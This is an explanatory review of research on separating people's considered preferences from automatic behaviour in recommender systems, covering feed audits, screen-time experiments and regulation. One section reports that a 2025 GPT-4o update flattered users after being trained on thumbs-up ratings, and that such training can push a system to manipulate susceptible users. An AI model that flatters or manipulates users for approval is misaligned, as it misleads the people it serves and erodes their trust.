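The model was fitted to three days of notification data from millions of users. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given one observed behaviour. Before any behaviour is observed, this probability is 50 per cent.

| Behaviour | Ignoring that people look before they press the button | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
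| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Lingered for more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

In the first version of Milli and colleagues' model, clicking on a notification seemed to be a sign of disliking it. They found that people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding to see fewer like it. People who have clicked on a notification they don't value are therefore more likely to press the button for seeing fewer. If people press the button on 4 per cent of the notifications they click on, and this is 20 per cent of the ones they don't value rather than 10 per cent, then they didn't value a fifth of what they clicked on rather than two-fifths.

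The correction makes sense, but the researchers knew they needed one because the first results looked wrong. Their expectations about which behaviours show value therefore acted as a second anchor. They accept that engagement figures can't validate a measure designed to differ from engagement, and suggest comparing it with surveys and watching whether more users complain or leave. Of the checks they describe, they carried out only one, which was whether the relationships between the signals looked sensible.

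The method could also miss automatic behaviour entirely. Someone who can't look away from celebrity gossip may never press "See less often", and the model would then take twelve seconds of staring as very strong evidence of value. Milli and colleagues considered using the "favourite" button as an anchor but rejected it because people also press it to bookmark a post or politely end a conversation. "See less often" is probably a better anchor, but people can press it in a bad mood, and users who want to see less gossip may not trust themselves to ask for it.

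### Whether people come back

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) looks at whether people return to a platform rather than at what they click on. Clicks, likes and viewing time reflect both useful and impulsive reading. Agarwal and colleagues expect useful content to produce a lasting increase in how likely people are to return, and the effect of clickbait to wear off quickly.

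They describe visits with a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen, in which earlier activity makes further visits more or less likely. A simple version would be

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_i \left[\, u_i\, 2^{-(t-t_i)/h_2} + g_i\, 2^{-(t-t_i)/h_1} \right]$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of visits at time $t$ and $\lambda_0$ is the person's usual rate. Item $i$, which the person saw at time $t_i$, adds a lasting effect $u_i$ that comes from its usefulness and a brief effect $g_i$ that comes from instant gratification. The half-lives $h_2$ and $h_1$ are the times each effect takes to halve, and $h_2$ is much longer.

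Suppose the lasting effect halves every two weeks and the brief one every day. A useful article has $u = 1$ and $g = 0$, and a piece of clickbait has $u = 0$ and $g = 4$. After a day, the clickbait still has about twice the effect of the article (2 against 0.95). After a week, the article's effect is 0.71 and the clickbait's is 0.03. A learner with enough visits to analyse could estimate the two effects separately and recommend content for its lasting effect. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible if their model is right, and test it on simulated data.

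The assumption is reasonable for clickbait but questionable for habits and addictions. Smokers keep buying cigarettes for decades. Someone who habitually opens an app at breakfast may keep doing so long after it has stopped being useful, and the model would attribute this lasting effect to the app's value. The model could also undervalue services that solve a problem for good, since someone who finds a clear answer to a tax question has no reason to come back the next day.

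People may also visit less because they have had enough of something they like. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models this with a second hidden variable, the user's interest, which declines with heavy use. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that better retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, but its model measures only how recommendations affect what people choose. The link between returning to a service and benefiting from it is still largely an assumption.

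### Pursuing a goal or following a rule

Another way to sort behaviour is by which kind of description predicts it better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device", which follows fixed rules about what to do in each situation, with describing it as an "agent", which does whatever best achieves some goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a device that switches on below 20 degrees or as an agent that tries to keep the room at 20.

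Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the rules. The agent's likelihood comes from inverse reinforcement learning and allows for occasional mistakes.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible rule specified which way the triangle moved next, based on its last move and whatever was in front of it.

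| What the triangle did | Better description |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Agent, if the test allows for changes of goal |
| Moved at random | Device (92 per cent probability) |

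The test resembles outcome devaluation, since a habit is roughly a rule and a planned act serves a goal. For the commuter who ignored the shortcut, it would compare the rule "turn left at the church" with the goal of getting to work quickly. Suppose either description allows for a 5 per cent chance of a slip each morning. The probability of ten left turns with the shortcut open is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6, under the rule and practically zero under the goal. The observer would be almost certain that the commuter was following a rule.

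But this depends on which goals the observer considers. If the list also includes enjoying the view of the church, with equal weight, the average for the goals rises to 0.3 and the probability of a rule falls to 67 per cent. With a long enough list, some goal will fit almost any habit. Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may look like an agent when the set of goals is very general, and they suggest lowering the starting probability of agents to compensate.

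The test would be fairly good at finding habits that had outlived their purpose, if circumstances had changed enough to expose them. It would be much worse at separating automatic from deliberate behaviour. Orseau and colleagues say that part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is best described as wanting to win, even though it picks moves without looking ahead. By the same reasoning, the typist's keystrokes would count as an agent's behaviour, and so would the Parkinson's patient's gambling. Counting the keystrokes is useful to a value learner, but counting the gambling could be harmful.

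Nobody seems to have used the test to classify a real person's actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small grids, and attempts a related method in more complex environments. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent always depends on the frame of reference the observer chooses. For the commuter, that choice includes whether to put "enjoys the church" on the list.

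### Asking, interrupting and offering limits

All these methods use behaviour that people would have produced anyway. A learner can often find out more by acting and watching how people respond.

The simplest method is to ask people how long they want to spend on a platform and compare the answer with how long they actually spend. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, a user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$ wants to see 5 items and sees 14, so the platform can estimate $p$ from the gap of 9. Reducing the gap should not become the goal, because people who never visit have no gap. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) goes further than surveys by letting people control a recommender system in ordinary language. Someone could ask for fewer videos about celebrities without having to find a setting that roughly matches the request. People may still make up reasons, as they did in the choice-blindness experiments,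 but it is easier to say correctly what they want to see next than to explain their past choices.

Interrupting people works without relying on what they say. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a break into the stream, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. Someone who is still interested will carry on afterwards, while someone who is only hooked will tend to leave. If the break always worked and had no other effect, the proportion who left immediately would be the proportion who had wanted to stop. In practice some hooked users will carry on regardless, and some interested ones will leave because the break annoyed them. If 60 per cent of hooked users and 5 per cent of interested users leave at a break, and 27 per cent leave altogether, then 40 per cent were hooked:

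$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.27$$

The platform would need another source for the 60 and the 5.

Autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, has the opposite effect to a break: it gives system 2 fewer chances to intervene. If turning it on increases the viewing of gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. An assistant could run similar experiments at home, such as putting the crisps on a high shelf for a week to see whether the owner fetches a ladder. Fetching one would suggest more than a reflex, though the motive could still be a strong craving.

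The third method is to offer people a way to limit themselves in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that a platform is gaining time at its users' expense if more and more of them set time limits as it gets better at holding their attention. Accepting a limit is fairly strong evidence that someone wants to do less of something, because a contented person would have little reason to accept one. Refusing a limit is weaker evidence that someone is content. Naive Alice, who set off for the vegetarian café and ended up with donuts, would have refused a limit on donuts because she didn't expect to need it. Offering her the limit again after she had eaten the donuts would be more informative.

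### One signal has to be trusted in advance

Each of these methods must go beyond the behaviour itself and assume that some signal is a good guide to what people value, then use that signal to interpret the rest.

| Method | What the designer has to trust |
|---|---|
| Comparing signals | Slower, more effortful responses |
| Surveying a small sample | Considered answers |
| Response times | That people choose quickly because they have a strong preference |
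| The model of scrolling | The decision to open the app |
| Anchoring | "See less often" |
| Return visits | Effects on visits that last |
| Agents and devices | The observer's list of possible goals |
| Breaks and limits | What people do after a pause, or choose in advance |

One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A platform can check "See less often" against a survey, but it then has to assume that the survey is accurate.

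Comparing signals is still worthwhile because they fail in different ways. Habit can keep someone returning to an app for years, but it is less likely to make them say in a survey that the time was well spent, or refuse a usage limit after a wasted evening. If the return visits, the survey answer and the response to a limit all agree, the system can be more confident than it could be from any one of them. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a cause, as a long-time smoker's habit and stated opinion of smoking may.

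Designers can also avoid destroying good evidence of people's preferences. When the pantry took over the weekly shop, it could have preserved the evidence from its owner's shopping choices by asking once a week, soon after a meal, how many crisps to order and in what size.

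## Are people better served when systems give automatic behaviour less weight?

If a pantry system asked its owner each week how many crisps to order, instead of counting the empty bags, it would probably order fewer. That would serve the owner better only if the weekly answer is a better guide than the empty bags to what the owner will be glad of. Most research on this question compares what a system delivers with what people say they want. A few experiments are more informative because they change what people get and then measure how they fare.

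### Films recommended by strangers

Psychologists have often found that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether an algorithm would pick up this extra prejudice. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from lists that showed three at a time. Each film came with a real review and an invented recommender, such as "Amanda A.", whose name suggested a race and a gender. They assigned the names at random, so the films could not explain a preference for one group of recommenders. They told some participants that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. They gave others five minutes, warned them that this was not much time, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

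The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. They used both to rank films for the same people, whose choices they had kept out of the training. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men. The table shows how much more often people chose a film when the recommender shared their race or gender, and how much higher the algorithms ranked such films.

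| Experiment | Unhurried choices | Rushed choices | Ranking trained on unhurried choices | Ranking trained on rushed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 adults | 0.9 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Agan and colleagues give 1.4 and 3.1 points for the choices in the first experiment.)

Time pressure increased the bias in the first experiment but not in the second, where neither gap in people's choices was distinguishable from zero. The rankings were still biased. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes random variation, and that a ranking keeps the order of the predictions but discards their size. Suppose a person's own group recommends 21 of 42 films, and the algorithm predicts an 18.1 per cent chance that the person will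 choose each of these and an 18.0 per cent chance for each of the rest. All 21 go to the top of the list, with an average position of 11, compared with 32 for the others, although people hardly distinguish between the two sets.

A ranking would magnify chance differences between the two sets of training choices in the same way, so the second experiment is better evidence that rankings exaggerate small biases than that haste creates them. In 2025, Agan registered plans for a follow-up, also called *Automating Automaticity*, with two larger experiments of 1,600 white men each. One of them cuts the rushed condition to one minute. The registry entry lists no results.

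In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues tested how people choose from a biased list. White men in a hurry favoured their own group by 0.8 points when the films appeared in random order. When an algorithm trained on earlier rushed choices ordered them, the gap was 4.3 points, probably because people start at the top of the list. A system that kept learning from such choices would count the effect of its own ranking as a stronger preference.

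### Friends' posts on Facebook

The same researchers then studied two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people mostly scroll past without much thought, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, people said they deliberated more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, though the difference was modest. If automatic behaviour makes algorithms more biased, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

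Agan and colleagues had 662 American users share their screens and go through the first 60 posts in their feeds. For each post from a person, users rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7, and an assistant noted the poster's apparent race. A group of 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions. Among posts that users said they wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.2 places higher on average. That is about 70 per cent of the 1.7 places by which a post ranked higher when it was one standard deviation more interesting to the user (the standard deviation measures how widely a user's ratings vary). The users' ratings showed no detectable preference for posts by people of their own race.

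People You May Know showed no detectable bias, and the data rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places. In India, where the comparison was between Hindus and Muslims in a sample of 200 users, News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religion 1.1 places higher. Friend suggestions again showed no clear bias, but the sample was too small to rule out a bias of up to 0.8 places.

Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see how Facebook's algorithms work and that the two algorithms differ in other ways. They also consider whether users politely overstated their interest in posts by people of other races. Nobody had told participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. The researchers add that politeness should have affected the friend suggestions too. However, participants rated how familiar each suggested friend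 was, and people have little reason to be polite about that, which weakens this last argument. Closer friendships between people of the same race could also explain the result. Family ties do not account for it, but people may message and meet friends of their own race more often, and Facebook may respond to that.

The audit shows that News Feed departs from what people say they want, but nobody received a corrected feed, so the audit can't show whether one would make them happier. A shift of one place in a list of 60 may be too small for a user to notice, though it could matter across billions of users.

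### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Smitha Milli, who had helped develop the method based on the "See less often" button, later led an audit of Twitter, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for each person. They compared these with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which reflect a fairly deliberate choice of whom to follow. Participants judged all the tweets in random order.

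| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Political hostility | +0.24 |
| Their own opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

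The last two differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than one of the latest tweets about 52 times in 100. If both tweets were political, it would be rated higher about 45 times in 100. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The extra time seems to have given users very little more of what they said they wanted, and somewhat less in the case of politics.

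Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed avoided this side effect. The pool was only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents to promote.

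Slower choices may not always be less prejudiced. On Facebook, people's stated interests were less biased by race than the ranking was, but on Twitter, people's stated wishes favoured their own political side more than the ranking did. The Twitter result suggests that political favouritism is partly deliberate. A system that gave automatic behaviour less weight might therefore serve readers' wishes better while showing them less from people they disagree with.

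Newer studies of the platform, now called X, also find a gap between engagement and what people care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 users about their values and examined their feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people often reply to what angers them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when users built feeds around values they chose, the order of posts was unrelated to the engagement ranking.

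Two experiments changed people's feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Engagement measured afterwards would partly reflect tastes that the feed had helped to create. In the other experiment, described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers gave some users a feed that played down very frequent posters and toxic posts. These users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much. This suggests that a platform can give up some engagement-based ranking without making people enjoy it less, but it doesn't show that they benefit.

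### Paying people to scroll less, and letting them limit themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) provides the most direct evidence about how much use is unwanted. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and had two separate treatments.

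One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than other participants, a drop of 39 per cent. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less evidently made people want them less later, as one would expect of a habit.

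Another group could set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override them. Participants weren't paid to set limits, yet 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and kept using them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests that some of their use was unwanted.

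Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is larger than 22 minutes because today's unwanted use feeds tomorrow's habit. A rough calculation shows how. The after-effects of the payments were 19 minutes and then 12, so if they kept shrinking at the same rate, the next would be about 7.6. Adding all of them to the original 56 minutes gives a multiplier for a lasting change:

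$$22 \times \left(1 + \frac{19 + 12 + 7.6 + \cdots}{56}\right) \approx 22 \times 1.9 \approx 42$$

This is close to the 48 minutes from the full model, which relies on further assumptions about how habits build up and fade. Caution is also needed because the participants had chosen to join a study of screen time, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal. Without that guidance, fewer might have set limits. The figure of 31 per cent also depends on taking people's advance plans as the right standard, a normative assumption of the kind Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state openly.

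Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as using their phones for longer than they intended. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The increase from the time limits was 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the cost of unwanted use in the United States at about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. On these figures, people would benefit from scrolling less but would lose much more if the platforms disappeared.

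Participants differed widely from the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. If a platform treated everyone as average and cut each person's use by 48 minutes a day, someone with 5 unwanted minutes would lose 43 minutes that they wanted, while someone with 100 unwanted minutes would still have 52.

### Using a platform one would rather did not exist

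Estimates of what a platform is worth to its users usually assume that everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, dropped this assumption in experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The experiments included more than 1,000 students (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). By the standard measure, students benefited from both platforms, but the benefit became a loss once the researchers accounted for how much worse off people are when they are off a platform that everyone else is on. Many active users would have preferred a world without the platform.

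Someone can sensibly keep using a service they would like to see abolished. Suppose a student rates life on an app with all their friends at 5, being the only one to leave at 0, and life with nobody on the app at 7. The student does better by staying, and would say so if asked whether to delete the account, but would gain 2 points if everybody left.

This student may have thought carefully about leaving the app and decided against it, so a learner that discarded every impulsive tap would still infer that the app was good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling would make the same mistake, because it treats the decision to open the app as a reliable sign of what the user wants. To find out whether the app is good for the student, a system would have to ask about a situation that the student cannot bring about alone.

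Australia has tried to get young teenagers off social media together by banning it for children under 16. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied, and about two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought it worthwhile. When most teenagers ignore the ban, those who obey it give up social media while most of their peers still use it.

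### The thumbs-up button and flattery

Chatbot developers often learn from explicit ratings, which can mislead them just as scrolling time can. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The company's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

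The effect depends on how much weight the ratings get. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, and users rate them 3 and 6. If training adds the ratings at half weight, the honest answer scores higher, 9.5 to 9. If it adds the same ratings at full weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 12 to 11.

Pressing thumbs-up is intended, conscious and easy to refrain from, so a rule against automatic behaviour would have kept these ratings. Their weakness is that people give them as soon as they have read an answer, when they know whether it was pleasant but often can't yet know whether the advice was any good. Such judgements lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's conditions require for them to be trustworthy. Training on these ratings can also lead a system to manipulate the users most open to manipulation.

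After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for holding back a release. In August 2025 it said it cared less about how long people spent using the product than about whether they had done what they came for, and that it also looked at whether they returned. Judging usefulness over a longer period deals with the problem of timing. Return visits are a less reliable sign that people are well served, since a lonely person may come back to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

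### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial, according to a policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. The European Commission also issued a preliminary finding in 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. New York prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent.

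These decisions are weak evidence on whether people would be better served by a different use of their data. A jury decides whether a company was at fault in one person's case, and a preliminary finding is open to challenge. But the decisions give companies a reason to measure unwanted use. So far, academics have done most of this measurement, with small samples and no access to the platforms' records.

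Courts may struggle to tell an addictive feature from one that is merely enjoyable, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues propose asking what users would choose in advance. By this definition, autoplay is addictive if people who know what it does would switch it off for next week, even if they never switch it off in the middle of a video. If they would happily allow themselves more time because of it, it is simply a good feature. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction, and a platform could do some of it by offering the off switch at different times of day.

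### The case for going by what people do

Engagement is useful evidence of what people want, and a company could fairly say that its measures are right on average. They can still be wrong for many people or for some kinds of content. On Facebook, the posts that people wanted to see tended to rank higher. Twitter's users slightly preferred its selection overall, but they wanted the political tweets less. Of Allcott and colleagues' participants, 42 per cent did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and most thought that their phones made their lives better, but 40 per cent wished to cut their phone use by more than a fifth.

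Stated wishes are also an imperfect guide to what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should put first. Their answers partly reflected what they thought other people ought to see. Someone can sincerely believe that feeds should carry more news about local government without wanting to read any. If a system treated this belief as a personal interest, the feed would carry more worthwhile news but bore the user, who would probably close it.

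The more basic objection is that discounting what people do is paternalistic. A woman who watches celebrity gossip for an hour has chosen it over everything else on her phone, and a designer who treats the hour as a lapse is substituting their judgement for hers. Designers may also apply the label "automatic" selectively, seeing compulsion more readily in gossip than in chess videos, even if people watch both in the same half-attentive way. Caplan would add that most people who say they want to scroll less could do so right away.

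Part of the answer is that a platform has to weigh its users' behaviour somehow. The same woman may have followed three science channels, told a survey that she wanted less gossip and set a limit that she then overrode. Ranking by viewing time gives these acts little or no weight. They are as much hers as the viewing, so giving them more weight doesn't impose anybody else's values on her.

The objection is much stronger when a system acts on what other people have said. If 70 per cent of those who watch gossip late at night regret it, a platform that removed gossip from all their feeds would overrule the 30 per cent who don't. It could instead ask each viewer whether they want less. Those without regrets would spend a few seconds answering and keep the videos they enjoy every night.

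Allcott and colleagues tested ways to help people keep to their own plans while still letting them change their minds. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait is enough to let people decide after it has passed, and someone with a good reason to continue loses only a few minutes. They have not yet reported which version works best.

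They also suggest that governments could require default limits that users can change. Such defaults would still affect usage, because so many people keep whatever they are given, as the pension studies found. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have set a default limit of 30 minutes a day for social media. Allcott and colleagues' participants used the six apps for about 155 minutes a day, and the model implies that without self-control problems they would still have chosen about 107. Many people who kept a 30-minute default would therefore have ended up with much less time than they wanted. Prompting each person to choose a limit, as the experiment did, leaves that decision with them.
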